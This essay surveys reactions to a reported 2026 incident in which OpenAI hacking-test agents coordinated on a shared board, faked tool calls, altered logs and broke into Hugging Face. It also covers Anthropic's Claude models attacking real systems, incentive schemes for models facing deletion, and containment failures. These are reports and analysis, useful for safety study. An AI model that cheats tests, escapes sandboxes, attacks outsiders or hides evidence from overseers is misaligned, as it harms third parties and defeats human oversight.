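OpenAI had stopped training and using IM1 by the end of July, so in the most important case it did much of what he wanted. It is harder to decide which other models the rule should cover. Agents from more than one training run left the early notes in May, and a model can pass on its habits without using the board, for instance if a developer trains another model on its outputs. OpenAI plans to test internal models that serve as teachers for others, which suggests that it sees this risk. A company that applied the rule strictly could lose months of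 work on several models because of contamination that it might not be able to detect in most of them.

Mowshowitz would have applied the rule even if one of the agents had told staff about the message board. He would have been more hopeful about the model, but he would still have recommended going back to older weights. This consistency causes problems for his other proposals.

### Whom should an agent tell?

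Hardly any of the July agents thought of alerting a person, and none did. Mowshowitz says an obvious first step is to give agents a way to report such problems. They need an address to write to and a consistent idea of what to report.

Mowshowitz suggested a rule based on how good professionals behave. An agent may tell its user or developer about a problem, and in extreme cases it could warn an outside party about events it has observed. It should be very reluctant to report its own user, who must be able to rely on its discretion. He compared this to a lawyer's duty: a lawyer needs a very strong reason to act against a client but owes strangers much less.

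Mowshowitz would extend the same loyalty to a user that is itself an AI, which makes his rule hard to apply to what happened in July. Many agents on the message board were taking assignments from a coordinator. If the coordinator counted as their user, then under his rule they should have been discreet when someone most needed to know. The rule works only if agents can tell a legitimate instruction from one that another agent has made up. OpenAI plans to train models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Mowshowitz warned against simply raising or lowering a model's overall level of trust, because a useful model has to learn whom to trust and for what. He also thinks OpenAI's training, more than Anthropic's, encourages models to see other models as peers and keeps them at a distance from people. If that is true, it could help explain why agents turned to each other for help.

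Unwanted messages are a more practical obstacle. In AI Village, a project that lets agents pursue open-ended goals in public, one agent sent a thank-you email to the programmer Rob Pike, who was furious. Mowshowitz thought Pike had overreacted but had a point about his wasted time. He doesn't think a serious warning wastes anyone's time in the same way, even if it proves mistaken. He proposed a standard procedure for sending such warnings to people who have volunteered to receive them, perhaps with another AI sorting the messages first. He suggested that a newspaper such as The New York Times could run an inbox for them.

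Sorting true reports from false ones matters more than Mowshowitz acknowledges. OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents at once, so even a low rate of false reports could make the true ones hard to find. A report also doesn't guarantee a response. OpenAI's staff understood on 27 June that agents were using a message board and let the run continue, so an agent's warning that week might have reached people who already knew.

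### Why a doomed model would stay silent

A way to report misconduct works best for an agent that has done nothing wrong. An agent that has joined in may also implicate the model it runs on by reporting. If the developer will discard that model either way, and its main goal is survival, it has nothing to gain by confessing. Mowshowitz discussed this problem under the heading "The Punishment For Being Late Is Death". The phrase alludes to a story about a Chinese revolt in 209 BC, in which conscripts delayed by rain rebelled because lateness and rebellion were both punishable by death.

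Suppose surviving undetected is worth 1 to a model and being deleted is worth 0, and its developer will find out with probability p if the model stays silent. Silence is then worth 1 − p on average. If the developer deletes models that confess, confession is worth 0, so silence is better unless discovery is certain.

Now suppose the developer deletes a model that it catches but preserves one that confesses, though only in a restricted form. If the model values restricted preservation at r and the chance of discovery is p, confessing is better whenever r is greater than 1 − p. A model that values restricted preservation at 0.8 should confess if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. Better monitoring can therefore make up for a worse offer to some extent, and a better offer for worse monitoring.

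Mowshowitz made the same kind of argument without the calculation, comparing the offer to a plea deal. He cited Plan A, a proposal also known as AI 2040, which would give substantial rewards to models that come forward on their own. The main difficulty is that a generous reward for confessing also makes the offense less risky. He compared this to persuading a dictator to step down. The dictator needs a good enough reason to leave, but if the retirement is too comfortable, more people will want to become dictators.

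The model also has to believe the offer. Developers routinely test models with invented situations, so a model could reasonably suspect that a promised reward is part of another test. Mowshowitz wants companies to commit now to working out a fair reward once they understand what a particular model wants. He thinks this would be easy because they wouldn't have to settle the details yet. The commitment would be credible only if companies built a record of keeping such promises, and a company under commercial pressure might find reasons to delay.

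He worries that OpenAI isn't taking these questions seriously at all, but he also sees limits to the approach. A model might care about things besides its survival, including the harm a rebellion would do, just as some people have accepted certain death because resisting would have done too much harm. Mowshowitz also thinks a developer has already lost if it can rely only on a powerful model's selfish interests because the model no longer cares about doing right.

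How much any of this matters for July depends on what the agents wanted. If they wanted to pass their test, as Mowshowitz believes, an offer to preserve their weights would have meant little to them. Credit for reporting an impossible task would have been a better incentive, and OpenAI could easily have offered it.

### A museum of misaligned models

When Mowshowitz says a company should discard a model, he means nobody should use it for real work, inside the company or outside. He doesn't want the company to delete it. He suggested a "Museum of Misaligned Models", where such models would run on computers not connected to any network and could talk to visitors and to each other.

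One reason is that researchers could study IM1, and Mowshowitz wants OpenAI to take it out of encrypted storage so they can, once precautions are in place. The other reason is the incentive problem. He cited a finding that AI models often care much more about whether their weights survive at all than about how many copies are running. If so, running one copy occasionally could give a model most of what it wants while using very few resources, and r, as defined above, would be close to 1.

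But a museum open to every misaligned model would not by itself give any of them a reason to confess. Mowshowitz wants to preserve IM1 even though it never confessed. If the developer also preserves the models it catches, silence is worth (1 − p) + p × r, which is more than r as long as r is below 1 and discovery is uncertain. The museum can still reduce the advantage of silence to (1 − p) × (1 − r). With a 20 percent chance of discovery and r at 0.9, that advantage is only 0.08, so a small extra privilege for models that came forward would make confessing the better choice. A model that expects to be preserved in any case also has less reason to take desperate risks.

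Mowshowitz accepts that the museum would be unsafe for a model capable enough to talk its way out, though he thinks most models would become harmless over time as others overtook them. That seems right about direct attacks but less so about theft, because anyone who copied a model like IM1 would have a capable hacking tool, and it would become less useful to criminals only as fast as defenses improved. He presents the museum as an initial idea that others should work on much harder.

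### Compulsory investigations

Mowshowitz has fewer doubts about bringing in outsiders. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, and others called the METR and Redwood investigation a model for later ones but did not want to leave such work to voluntary arrangements. Mowshowitz agreed. He said that regular audits by designated outside bodies, with further investigations after serious incidents, would be an easy improvement and place little burden on companies.

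Mackenzie Arnold, who works on AI law, emphasized how much a voluntary arrangement changes the balance of power between investigator and company. Mowshowitz added that a legal duty would help even when a company would have agreed anyway, because investigators could write what they found without worrying whether the company would invite them back. He also wanted an outside investigation of Anthropic's own incidents, and thought a responsible company in its position would open the relevant logs.

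Some readers of his post wanted faster action. One proposed that Congress subpoena METR, because a subpoena would override its confidentiality agreement and could reveal more about what OpenAI had shown the investigators. Another objected that this would be a dishonest way for people close to METR to treat a company that had given it access. The objection has some merit, because companies that expect Congress to obtain whatever they show outside investigators will show them less unless the law requires it. Congress could also question OpenAI directly.

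A legal duty still needs a trigger. The company usually learns of an incident first but may not recognize what it has found. Mowshowitz thinks the world learned of the failures inside OpenAI only because agents attacked another company. A law that applied only to incidents with an outside victim would not have covered the break-in of 19 July. A law that let companies decide which internal events were serious would have depended on the same judgment that failed in June.

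He is much less enthusiastic about punishment. He doubts that criminal liability would help in this case and thinks civil liability mostly wouldn't either, because what happened was clearly an accident and penalties would teach companies to cover up the next one. He still wants courts or legislators to settle who is responsible, because he can't accept that nobody would be liable for a worse incident of the same kind.

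Mowshowitz's argument about cover-ups is sound but incomplete, and it resembles his argument about models. A company that expects the same penalty whether it discloses an incident or hides it has little reason to disclose it. But the usual remedy is to keep liability and punish concealment more heavily than the accident. Civil law also routinely makes people pay for accidents caused by carelessness, partly so that they take more care. Such a rule could influence decisions like the one to let the June run continue. Companies are most likely to cover up incidents that only they can see, which is a reason to combine liability with compulsory audits.

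### Would evidence persuade the people in charge?

Yo Shavit, who has worked on AI policy at OpenAI, called for companies to disclose evidence of misalignment widely. Shavit's reasoning was that skeptics won't support costly measures until they see that the problem is real, and most of the evidence is inside a few companies. Mowshowitz agreed that companies should release it, but was unsure whether he would make this the top priority. He thought Shavit had a naive view of how people respond to convincing information. Based on past experience, he expected disclosure to change some minds and some behavior at the margin, but not all that much.

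Mowshowitz's examples were two of the most powerful people in the industry. He thinks no evidence would persuade Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, because the idea that humanity could lose control makes no sense to Huang. Based on Elon Musk's first address to the staff of the coding company Cursor, he thinks Musk already believes that people won't be able to control advanced AI and is building it anyway so that he will be the one who builds it. Mowshowitz concluded that a workable plan must not give such people a veto.

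Evidence could in principle change Huang's mind, though Mowshowitz doubts it would. By Mowshowitz's account, more evidence of danger would not sway Musk, who already accepts the danger but disagrees about what follows from it. Shavit's proposal could still succeed without persuading either man. Legislators, company staff and customers have seen much less of the evidence and may respond differently, and they can put pressure on executives.

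Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI was taking the hack so seriously mainly because its newest systems were too misaligned to use. He feared that modest improvements would let the company convince itself that all was well. Events in September gave him some support but did not settle the matter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay warning that alignment was not keeping up with capabilities and that AI developers needed to find ways to cooperate and slow down. The essay is hard to reconcile with the idea that insiders can't be persuaded, and Mowshowitz praised it. But he also thought that parts of it, and the announcement of Astra's release, made the evidence sound far less alarming than it was.

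The agents' posts on public wikis, which outsiders found that month, show what wider disclosure might add. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, noted that these agents seemed to be working on a test of web research and had spent weeks exchanging messages to collaborate on it. They were not taking a hacking test, and they did far less damage than the July agents, so OpenAI could easily leave the episode out of its August account. But the episode was strong evidence that the cooperation did not depend on ExploitGym, which is the kind of information Shavit wanted companies to publish.

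## Scott Alexander: what the hack says about older arguments for AI risk

Scott Alexander expected more from such evidence than Mowshowitz did. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has spent years arguing, against people who call it speculation, that advanced AI could destroy humanity. He has come to think most people won't accept an obvious problem until it happens. That depresses him but also gives him some hope, because they do pay attention once it has.

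Alexander's two main posts on the hack date from 24 and 30 July, a month before the reports of 26 August, so they aren't his verdict on either report. He relied on OpenAI's early statements and press coverage, and he got some details wrong. For example, he guessed that the unreleased model was GPT-6, and later apologized. But his main claim was that the hack was the kind of event that one side of the debate over AI risk had predicted and the other had dismissed.

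### "Only doing what it was told"

Alexander opened *The Hugging Face Incident*, on Astral Codex Ten, with five mitigating factors, so that nobody could accuse him of hiding them. The agents were taking a hacking test, which naturally suggests hacking. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, and it may have set up the test environment badly. Hugging Face used another AI to work out what had happened, so an optimist could count the episode as a success for defensive AI. AI models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently caught up with the best human hackers, so in a sense nobody should have been surprised.

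Six days later, Alexander took back most of his point about defense, writing in his Astral Codex Ten roundup that the attack had succeeded completely and that the defenders' AI had only read the records afterwards. Both claims go too far, since the agents never got past the scorer they imagined, and open-source models apparently did help close some back doors.

Alexander thought none of the five factors changed what the hack was. Some people said the AI was only doing what it was told, and he replied that this is "how misalignment was always going to work". His example is the paperclip maximizer, an old thought experiment in which someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible and it turns the whole world into paperclips, killing everyone.

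Alexander accepts that real misalignment will be more complicated than the paperclip story, but he disagrees with the many people who think large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, made the story obsolete. They argue that a language model has no goals and only predicts the next word of a text, which in practice means imitating people, so it will be nice if its developer asks it to imitate a nice person. Alexander's answer comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in April 2025. *AI 2027* argued that companies would want agents, so they would add a second kind of training that rewards success at tasks such as coding and hacking. A model trained this way would try to succeed at its current task and to gain abilities that made it more successful in general, and it would repeat whatever had helped it in the past. As an example of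 such repetition, Alexander cites OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 + 1 on about 5 percent of unrelated questions, apparently because training had rewarded calculator use.

The forecast deserves credit because it was published fifteen months before the hack and closely resembled the explanation OpenAI gave in August. But Alexander had helped write the prediction he was grading, and it is broad enough that either ruthless planning or pointless, habitual use of a calculator would confirm it. After July it is very hard to maintain the objection that language models only play nice characters and can't pursue an aim for days, but the hack gives less support to any detailed theory of what models want.

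Alexander could not yet tell whether the agents knew they were breaking the rules, so he turned to a similar case at Anthropic. Its Claude Mythos model had stumbled on the answer key to a test while Anthropic was trying out a tool that puts a model's internal activity into words. The tool showed Mythos planning how to cover its tracks. Alexander also mentioned a counterexample, in which Mythos hacked its way onto the internet and then posted details of the exploit on public websites to demonstrate its success. The July agents turned out to resemble Mythos in the answer-key case, since many of them wrote openly that they were cheating.

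By 30 July Alexander had a better reply to people who said the AI had only followed instructions. Agents in ExploitGym are told to use "the intended method", so these agents had disobeyed. But David Spies, who had studied the test's design, pointed out that software often has more than one flaw. According to Spies, the test's creators knew some tasks had unintended solutions, and instead of removing them, they added a language model to judge afterwards whether an agent had used the right one. An agent that saw two flaws would have to guess which one was intended. Alexander concluded that hacking the answer key was the only way to get a good score.

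OpenAI's scorer had no such judge, so this was true only of the test as the agents imagined it. Alexander's wider worry still applies. If training tasks have similar flaws, models will learn that honest work fails and hacking succeeds. OpenAI later found instances of rewarded cheating in its own training records.

### Why different goals call for the same means

The paperclip story is based on instrumental convergence, the idea Cotra relied on, which is that access, resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal. The idea also implies that an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't finish anything afterwards. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it before large language models existed.

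The argument assumes that the agent chooses its actions by their expected results, and that nothing else it cares about rules the means out. A simple model makes the conditions clearer. Let h be the agent's chance of finishing its task within the rules, and a its chance if it gets some forbidden access. Let d be the chance that someone stops it first, in which case it fails. Finally, let c be how much the agent minds breaking the rules, measured on the same scale. Breaking them is then the better choice when

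a × (1 − d) − c > h.

This condition doesn't depend on what the task is, so the argument covers many goals. Suppose access would give an agent a 60 percent chance of success, with a 30 percent risk that someone stops it. Breaking the rules is then worth 0.42 minus c. An agent with a 90 percent chance of succeeding honestly should stay within the rules even if it doesn't mind breaking them. If the task can't be done honestly, h is zero, and only the agent's scruples or a near-certainty of failure can keep it from breaking the rules.

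Developers can work on each of these quantities by repairing broken tasks, watching agents more closely and training them to care about the rules. In July, OpenAI had given many agents impossible tasks and was barely watching them, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the agents' scruples, and only a few had enough to refuse.

### How much can one exam show?

The attack fits the argument well in some respects. The agents had no assigned goal beyond passing a test, yet they went after internet access, login credentials and administrator rights. A later finding fits the argument better than anything Alexander knew at the time. The July agents carried on for days after they had working flags, because they prioritized fooling the scorer over stealing answers. A limited goal can evidently lead to an enormous effort if the agent is never certain it has met the goal. This counters a common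 objection to the paperclip story, that real tasks come to an end and an agent that has finished has no reason to continue.

Alexander also asked whether an agent would resist a shutdown that would hurt its score. According to the argument, an agent should value continuing to run only as long as that serves its goal. Some agents in July ended their runs to get information to the others. The historian Bregman (2026) quoted one that wrote, "I won't see the evidence after I exit". An agent that wanted to keep running for its own sake would probably have hesitated more. This is somewhat reassuring about single agents, but less so about a group that can continue without any particular member.

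Alexander also asked whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way in. The vetoed plan to email researchers is slight evidence that they might not have.

The claim that almost any goal leads to power-seeking is much broader than the evidence from one test. ExploitGym is about hacking, so the agents' goal and their means overlapped. A model that broke into a company to finish a poem would be much stronger evidence. OpenAI's agents also overstepped their limits in web research and office tasks, which supports the general claim better, even though they did much less harm there. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, had the same kind of task and read each other's messages, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200.

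It is also unclear how much the agents reasoned about what would help them reach their goal. Patel (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, described OpenAI as training the model to keep trying even at things that feel impossible, such as disproving mathematical conjectures that have stood for decades. When such a model needs the internet for a task but has no connection, it may try to break out mainly because breaking out has worked before. The July agents did write that access would be generally useful, so habit is not the whole explanation. But the balance between habit and reasoning matters a great deal for predictions about takeover. A habit should show up mostly in situations like those in training, whereas an agent that reasons generally about what would help it reach its goals could seek power over people in a situation it has never met. The hack gives little evidence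 about how strong the tendency to reason this way is.

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, warned others worried about misalignment against a related mistake. Many people he knew were saying the hack proved that current alignment techniques don't work. Shlegeris thought this was invalid because he suspected that OpenAI hadn't applied any alignment training to some of the models, and he feared that his side would overclaim and then look foolish. Alexander called the warning a useful reminder but pointed out that Shlegeris was guessing about the training. The guess is still hard to check because OpenAI redacted details of how it trained IM1. If Shlegeris is right, the hack shows what happens when a developer does little to align its agents, but not how well alignment techniques work.

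Alexander thought the agents had misbehaved but had not gone truly rogue, a distinction he took from the policy writer Samuel Hammond. A truly rogue AI, in this sense, has escaped its servers and is evading human control. Alexander asked how long it would take before an AI had both the ability and the motive to do that, but he didn't offer a date.

### Does small damage mean small danger?

As Alexander understood him, the economist Tyler Cowen drew some comfort from how little harm the hack did. Alexander replied that a cancer whose first symptom is a mild cough may still kill the patient, and that the attack on Pearl Harbor would not be harmless just because the first bomb hit an empty part of a ship. Some dangers start small and grow, and others have many chances to do damage. Alexander argued that once people know a danger is real, they should judge its size by what they know about such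 dangers in general.

These comparisons assume part of what is in dispute. Doctors know that cancers grow because they have seen many of them. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so Cowen has much less general knowledge to draw on and may reasonably lower his estimate of the danger after a mild first case. But he shouldn't lower it by much. Even if AI were very dangerous, the first accidents would probably be mild, because early models are weaker than later ones. The agents also weren't trying to hurt anyone, so the small amount of harm is weak evidence of what agents with worse aims could do.

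Alexander wrote that he found it hard to understand people who changed their minds because of the hack, since he thought it was entirely predictable. His view is consistent, but someone who was almost sure that something like this would happen learns very little when it does. The hack therefore gives him little reason to become more worried, though it does give skeptics a reason to move toward his position.

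### The word "magic"

In the same roundup, Alexander joined an exchange between Roon and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, about slowing AI down. He sided with Irving in hating the word "magic". He recalled skeptics saying that AI might be dangerous if someone could magically get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, scale models up a thousand times and stop them from making things up. Companies then got the money, scaled up the models and made them invent far fewer facts, all by ordinary methods. He thought people were making the same mistake about a global slowdown, for which there are plenty of specific plans.

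This is a good reply to anyone who uses the word "magic" in place of an argument. A skeptic who says a step would take magic hasn't named an obstacle, and engineers may know of solutions the skeptic hasn't considered. But Alexander picked examples that came true. People easily forget the mocked ideas that never worked, so his examples can't show how often such mockery is wrong.

His examples of past success at building larger models are also a poor guide to a slowdown or a takeover. Companies badly wanted more computing power and better models, and could pay for them. A slowdown requires rivals, and probably the United States and China, to accept a limit that each would like the others to observe first. A takeover would have to succeed despite people trying to prevent it.

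Alexander didn't think one company could achieve much by stopping alone. He estimated that removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10 percent, and perhaps speed it up, because its researchers and investors would move to competitors. He wanted companies to say openly that they would slow down if the others did. A day after he wrote this, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, though they did not promise to slow down. Alexander was delighted, and thought the letter raised humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

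### Pinker on intelligence

Alexander's best-known opponent that autumn was Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had written skeptically about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. On 20 September, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards clever put-downs, and repeated his view that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximizer.

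Alexander (2026) answered Pinker on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He addressed Pinker's arguments and also wrote that he would have liked to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker (2026) used that question as the first heading of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a very long essay published in the online magazine Quillette on 23 November. He was replying mainly to the October letter, but he also attacked *AI 2027*.

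Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals to dull people, smart people, AI and finally an all-knowing superintelligence. He regards any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can know only what it learns from observation and experiment, however well it reasons. Robbins's satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026) gave Pinker the point for calling intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir.

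Alexander replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He reminded Pinker of a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. Pinker had guessed that they wouldn't, and Alexander noted that an internal OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and previously open question about the equations of fluid flow. He also cited research that found a general factor of ability in animals as well as people, and observed that the AI models best at translation tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting too.

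Alexander clearly has the better record of predictions. But Pinker's point about knowledge doesn't depend on where progress stops, and the July agents illustrate it rather well. They were highly skilled hackers, but they believed in a check that didn't exist and couldn't discover the mistake by thinking harder alone. METR had also found agents much better at software than at stealth or strategy, which fits Pinker's picture of uneven ability. The agents still got into Hugging Face, however. An AI could be ignorant of many things and still be dangerous if it was better than its opponents at what mattered in a particular conflict.

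### Pinker on goals and doom

Pinker has also long argued that intelligence doesn't imply any particular desire. He holds that people associate intelligence with ambition because both evolved in humans, a competitive species, and that engineers need not build them together. A reader commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a 2022 discussion, quoted Pinker's mockery of the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination", and others complained that he seemed not to know the argument about means and ends. Pinker was still discussing the matter in late November, when the podcast host Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, included the question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power in the episode's list of questions.

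The readers had a point. Alexander can agree that intelligence doesn't create goals, because in his account the goals come from training and the agent seeks access in order to reach them. The July agents showed no sign of wanting to dominate anyone, and they broke into a company anyway. Pinker's argument is stronger against the later part of the story. *AI 2027* has an ending in which an AI cures most diseases, creates global stability and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people have become an impediment. An AI that did this would need aims that last for years and conflict with human survival. An agent that is trying to pass a test has no such aims, and Alexander's argument leaves open how likely they are to develop.

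Pinker opened his November essay with that ending, and noted that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker wrote as if 2027 might be the date of the catastrophe, but the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AI to reach general human ability.

According to Robbins, Pinker dismissed such odds as "moods with decimal points". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quoted with approval a similar, earlier complaint, in which he described AI doom as a chain of abstract reasoning that adds one dubious assumption after another. He is right that nobody can calculate these odds from past cases, and that a long series of assumptions is less likely to hold than any one of them. This counts heavily against a specific story such as the one in *AI 2027*, but less against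 the general worry, because there may be many ways to lose control, and a probability isn't small just because nobody can calculate it.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gave some evidence that the worry extends beyond his own circle and companies with something to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Pinker could answer that these figures only reflect other people's moods. The survey makes it harder to call the idea preposterous, but it can't show that the researchers' estimates are accurate.

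Pinker separates AI safety from AI doom. He accepts that AI has real dangers but warns that doomerism, a mostly hostile name for the belief that AI may well kill or permanently disempower humanity, could be counterproductive. According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. Both could therefore support stronger sandboxes, better monitoring and repaired tests after July. They have much more reason to disagree about a global slowdown, which is far easier to justify if the chance of extinction is one in four than if that number only expresses a mood.

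## The critics: an engineering failure described in human terms

Pinker doubts the theory behind the alarm. Other critics objected to the alarmed reading of the hack itself. They argued that OpenAI had put very persistent hacking agents in a leaky test environment and got roughly what anyone should have expected, and often added that words such as "civilization" and "sacrifice" made an engineering failure sound like an uprising.

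### A badly built sandbox

Security specialists made the engineering case in July, when they had little to go on except the two companies' first statements. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits told TechCrunch that the incident was "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Jake Williams of IANS Research also blamed OpenAI's controls. He said that when a company reports that its model escaped the sandbox, it may just be admitting that it built the sandbox wrong.

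In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) quoted both men and used their point to make an argument about regulation. She thought OpenAI's apology also advertised its models, because it described them as capable enough to have forced their way out, though she didn't accuse OpenAI of staging the hack. She worried that lawmakers would accept the company's description of the problem and choose the wrong remedy.

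The day after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Klonick considered this a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, but she saw the hack as a case of a company disabling its own safeguards, misconfiguring its containment and exposing someone else to harm without outside oversight. She wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits of testing, and liability for harm to third parties.

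The August reports supported much of this. The agents got out through a server they all shared, and OpenAI's staff had let an earlier run continue after learning what agents were doing there. A kill switch would have been of little use between 8 and 19 July, because nobody at OpenAI knew then that the agents needed to be stopped.

But poor containment explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why hundreds of them attacked it. A stronger sandbox would have stopped these agents without making them any less inclined to cheat. Guido, Williams and Klonick wrote before outsiders knew the size of the message board or had heard of the faked tool calls, so it would be unfair to fault them for omitting either. Haldar had the full reports and still called the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*.

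The two kinds of problem overlap. In early August the software developer Willison (2026) suspected that the key to the failure was that it began while OpenAI was training a new model. A grading program that rewards cheating has an ordinary engineering fault, but fixing it later doesn't undo what the model has learned. OpenAI evidently didn't think better containment was enough, since it announced stricter alignment requirements along with more isolated sandboxes.

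### Was it all predictable?

After the August reports, Jon Stokes, a co-founder of the technology site Ars Technica, made the fullest case that nothing new had happened. He argued that a persistent model that can't do its task honestly will look for another way, and will find one if its environment is leaky. He thought this explained nearly everything the agents did, except possibly their attempts to alter the logs.

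Mowshowitz replied that he was about as unsurprised as Stokes, and that predictable misconduct is worse news than a freak accident. The expected number of such attacks is the number of times the conditions occur multiplied by the chance that they lead to an attack. Stokes puts that chance close to one, so his account is reassuring only if the conditions become rare.

Faulty training environments aren't rare yet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze its production training environments (the tasks and the software around them) for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. It had already been looking for these faults for more than a year.

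Stokes could answer that predictable hazards are the ones engineers handle best. People install fuses, for example, because electrical fires are predictable. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to keep failing in predictable ways, each worse than the last. The July hack was predictable, but that doesn't prove him right. Whether failures get worse depends on whether companies repair their tasks and sandboxes as fast as they build more capable agents.

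Much of the argument conflated three questions: whether the hack was foreseeable, whether OpenAI could have prevented it, and whether it is a sign that stronger models will be dangerous.

*AI 2027*, for example, had predicted the failure in outline, but hardly anyone had foreseen the details. Even Cotra, who studies loss of control for a living, begins her post on Planned Obsolescence with what she had got wrong. Stokes gave his explanation after he knew the outcome, when almost any outcome is easier to explain. Mowshowitz also remembers plenty of people predicting that this sort of thing would not happen. How foreseeable the failure was matters mostly for blame, because OpenAI can't easily excuse a failure that anyone in its position should have expected.

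OpenAI could almost certainly have prevented the attack by checking that the tasks were solvable, keeping agents from writing to a shared server, or acting on the alert in June. None of this required a scientific advance. But companies in a hurry often skip precautions they know how to take. By spring, for example, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

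Neither answer settles how dangerous stronger models will be. That depends on what models do when containment fails, whether more capable models do more of it, and whether containment can keep up. Mowshowitz presumes that attackers will keep the advantage because they have to succeed only once. But an attacker who fails can set off an alarm, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July.

Stokes reasonably asked how rogue deployments could run unnoticed when computing power is so scarce and expensive. Mowshowitz answered that scarce computing power can still be bought at a price, and that many providers will sell it without asking questions. This is a fair reply about agents that rent computers on the open market. It is weaker if the deployment is inside an AI company, as in Cotra's scenario, because other teams there want the same chips and may ask where they have gone. The July attack doesn't settle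 the question, because the agents were using computing power that OpenAI had given them.

Stokes also thought METR had found what an organization with its beliefs would look for. Those beliefs could have affected which of the agents' activities got the most attention, but they can't explain away clear evidence of faked tool calls in 96 transcripts.

### Anthropic's models did it too, one at a time

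Anthropic has investigated four cases in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests, which suggests that the causes don't lie entirely in how OpenAI ran one test. The same outside partner built all four tests. Claude was told in each prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open.

Anthropic is most worried about Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in the main public repository for Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. Stopping may have been luck, because the model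 usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

In July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to operational failures. It later withdrew that judgment and attributed them to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four cases, so it accepts the critics' point about containment. But its change of mind is strong evidence that poor containment doesn't fully explain the cases, because an AI company has every reason to prefer to blame a misconfigured network.

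In each Claude run, a single agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or hide evidence, whereas OpenAI had trained IM1 to collaborate and let its agents share a server. A willingness to harm outsiders for the sake of a test result therefore seems fairly general, while the swarm and the faked records may have required training and a setup more like OpenAI's.

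Anthropic was also slow to detect incidents. Rep. Casar complained in a letter published by his office that one of them had gone unnoticed from April for roughly three months, and that the company began looking only after OpenAI's admission. The fourth case dated from January, and Anthropic's first search missed it. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, which is some reassurance about how often this happens.

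Critics who blamed the missing safeguards have a point here too. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It also thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Anthropic has some evidence that newer models behave better. In a simulated test that could not be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This counts against the expectation that each new generation will be worse. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so the result is a poor guide to what they would do on the real internet.

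### Training a model on 80 faulty environments

Anthropic also tried to produce the problem deliberately. It trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 of its own training environments that models had cheated on in real training runs or that reviewers had found open to cheating. Then it put the model into simulations of that summer's incidents. Another AI model made up the result of every command, so nothing the model attacked was real.

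The MINT Lab, an AI ethics research group, summarized the paper published with Anthropic's post. By the end of training, the model cheated in 40 percent of episodes. In a scenario modeled on the Hugging Face attack, it left its test environment in 11 percent of runs and attacked simulated Anthropic systems in 8 percent. Three of Anthropic's regular models launched no attacks in the same scenario.

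In one variation, which resembles the message board, the researchers left notes in the environment from an earlier agent that had refused on ethical grounds to upload something malicious. The attack rate rose to 76 percent. Perhaps the model mainly learned from the notes that an attack was possible. If so, an agent that posts its objections where others can read them may do more harm than one that stays silent.

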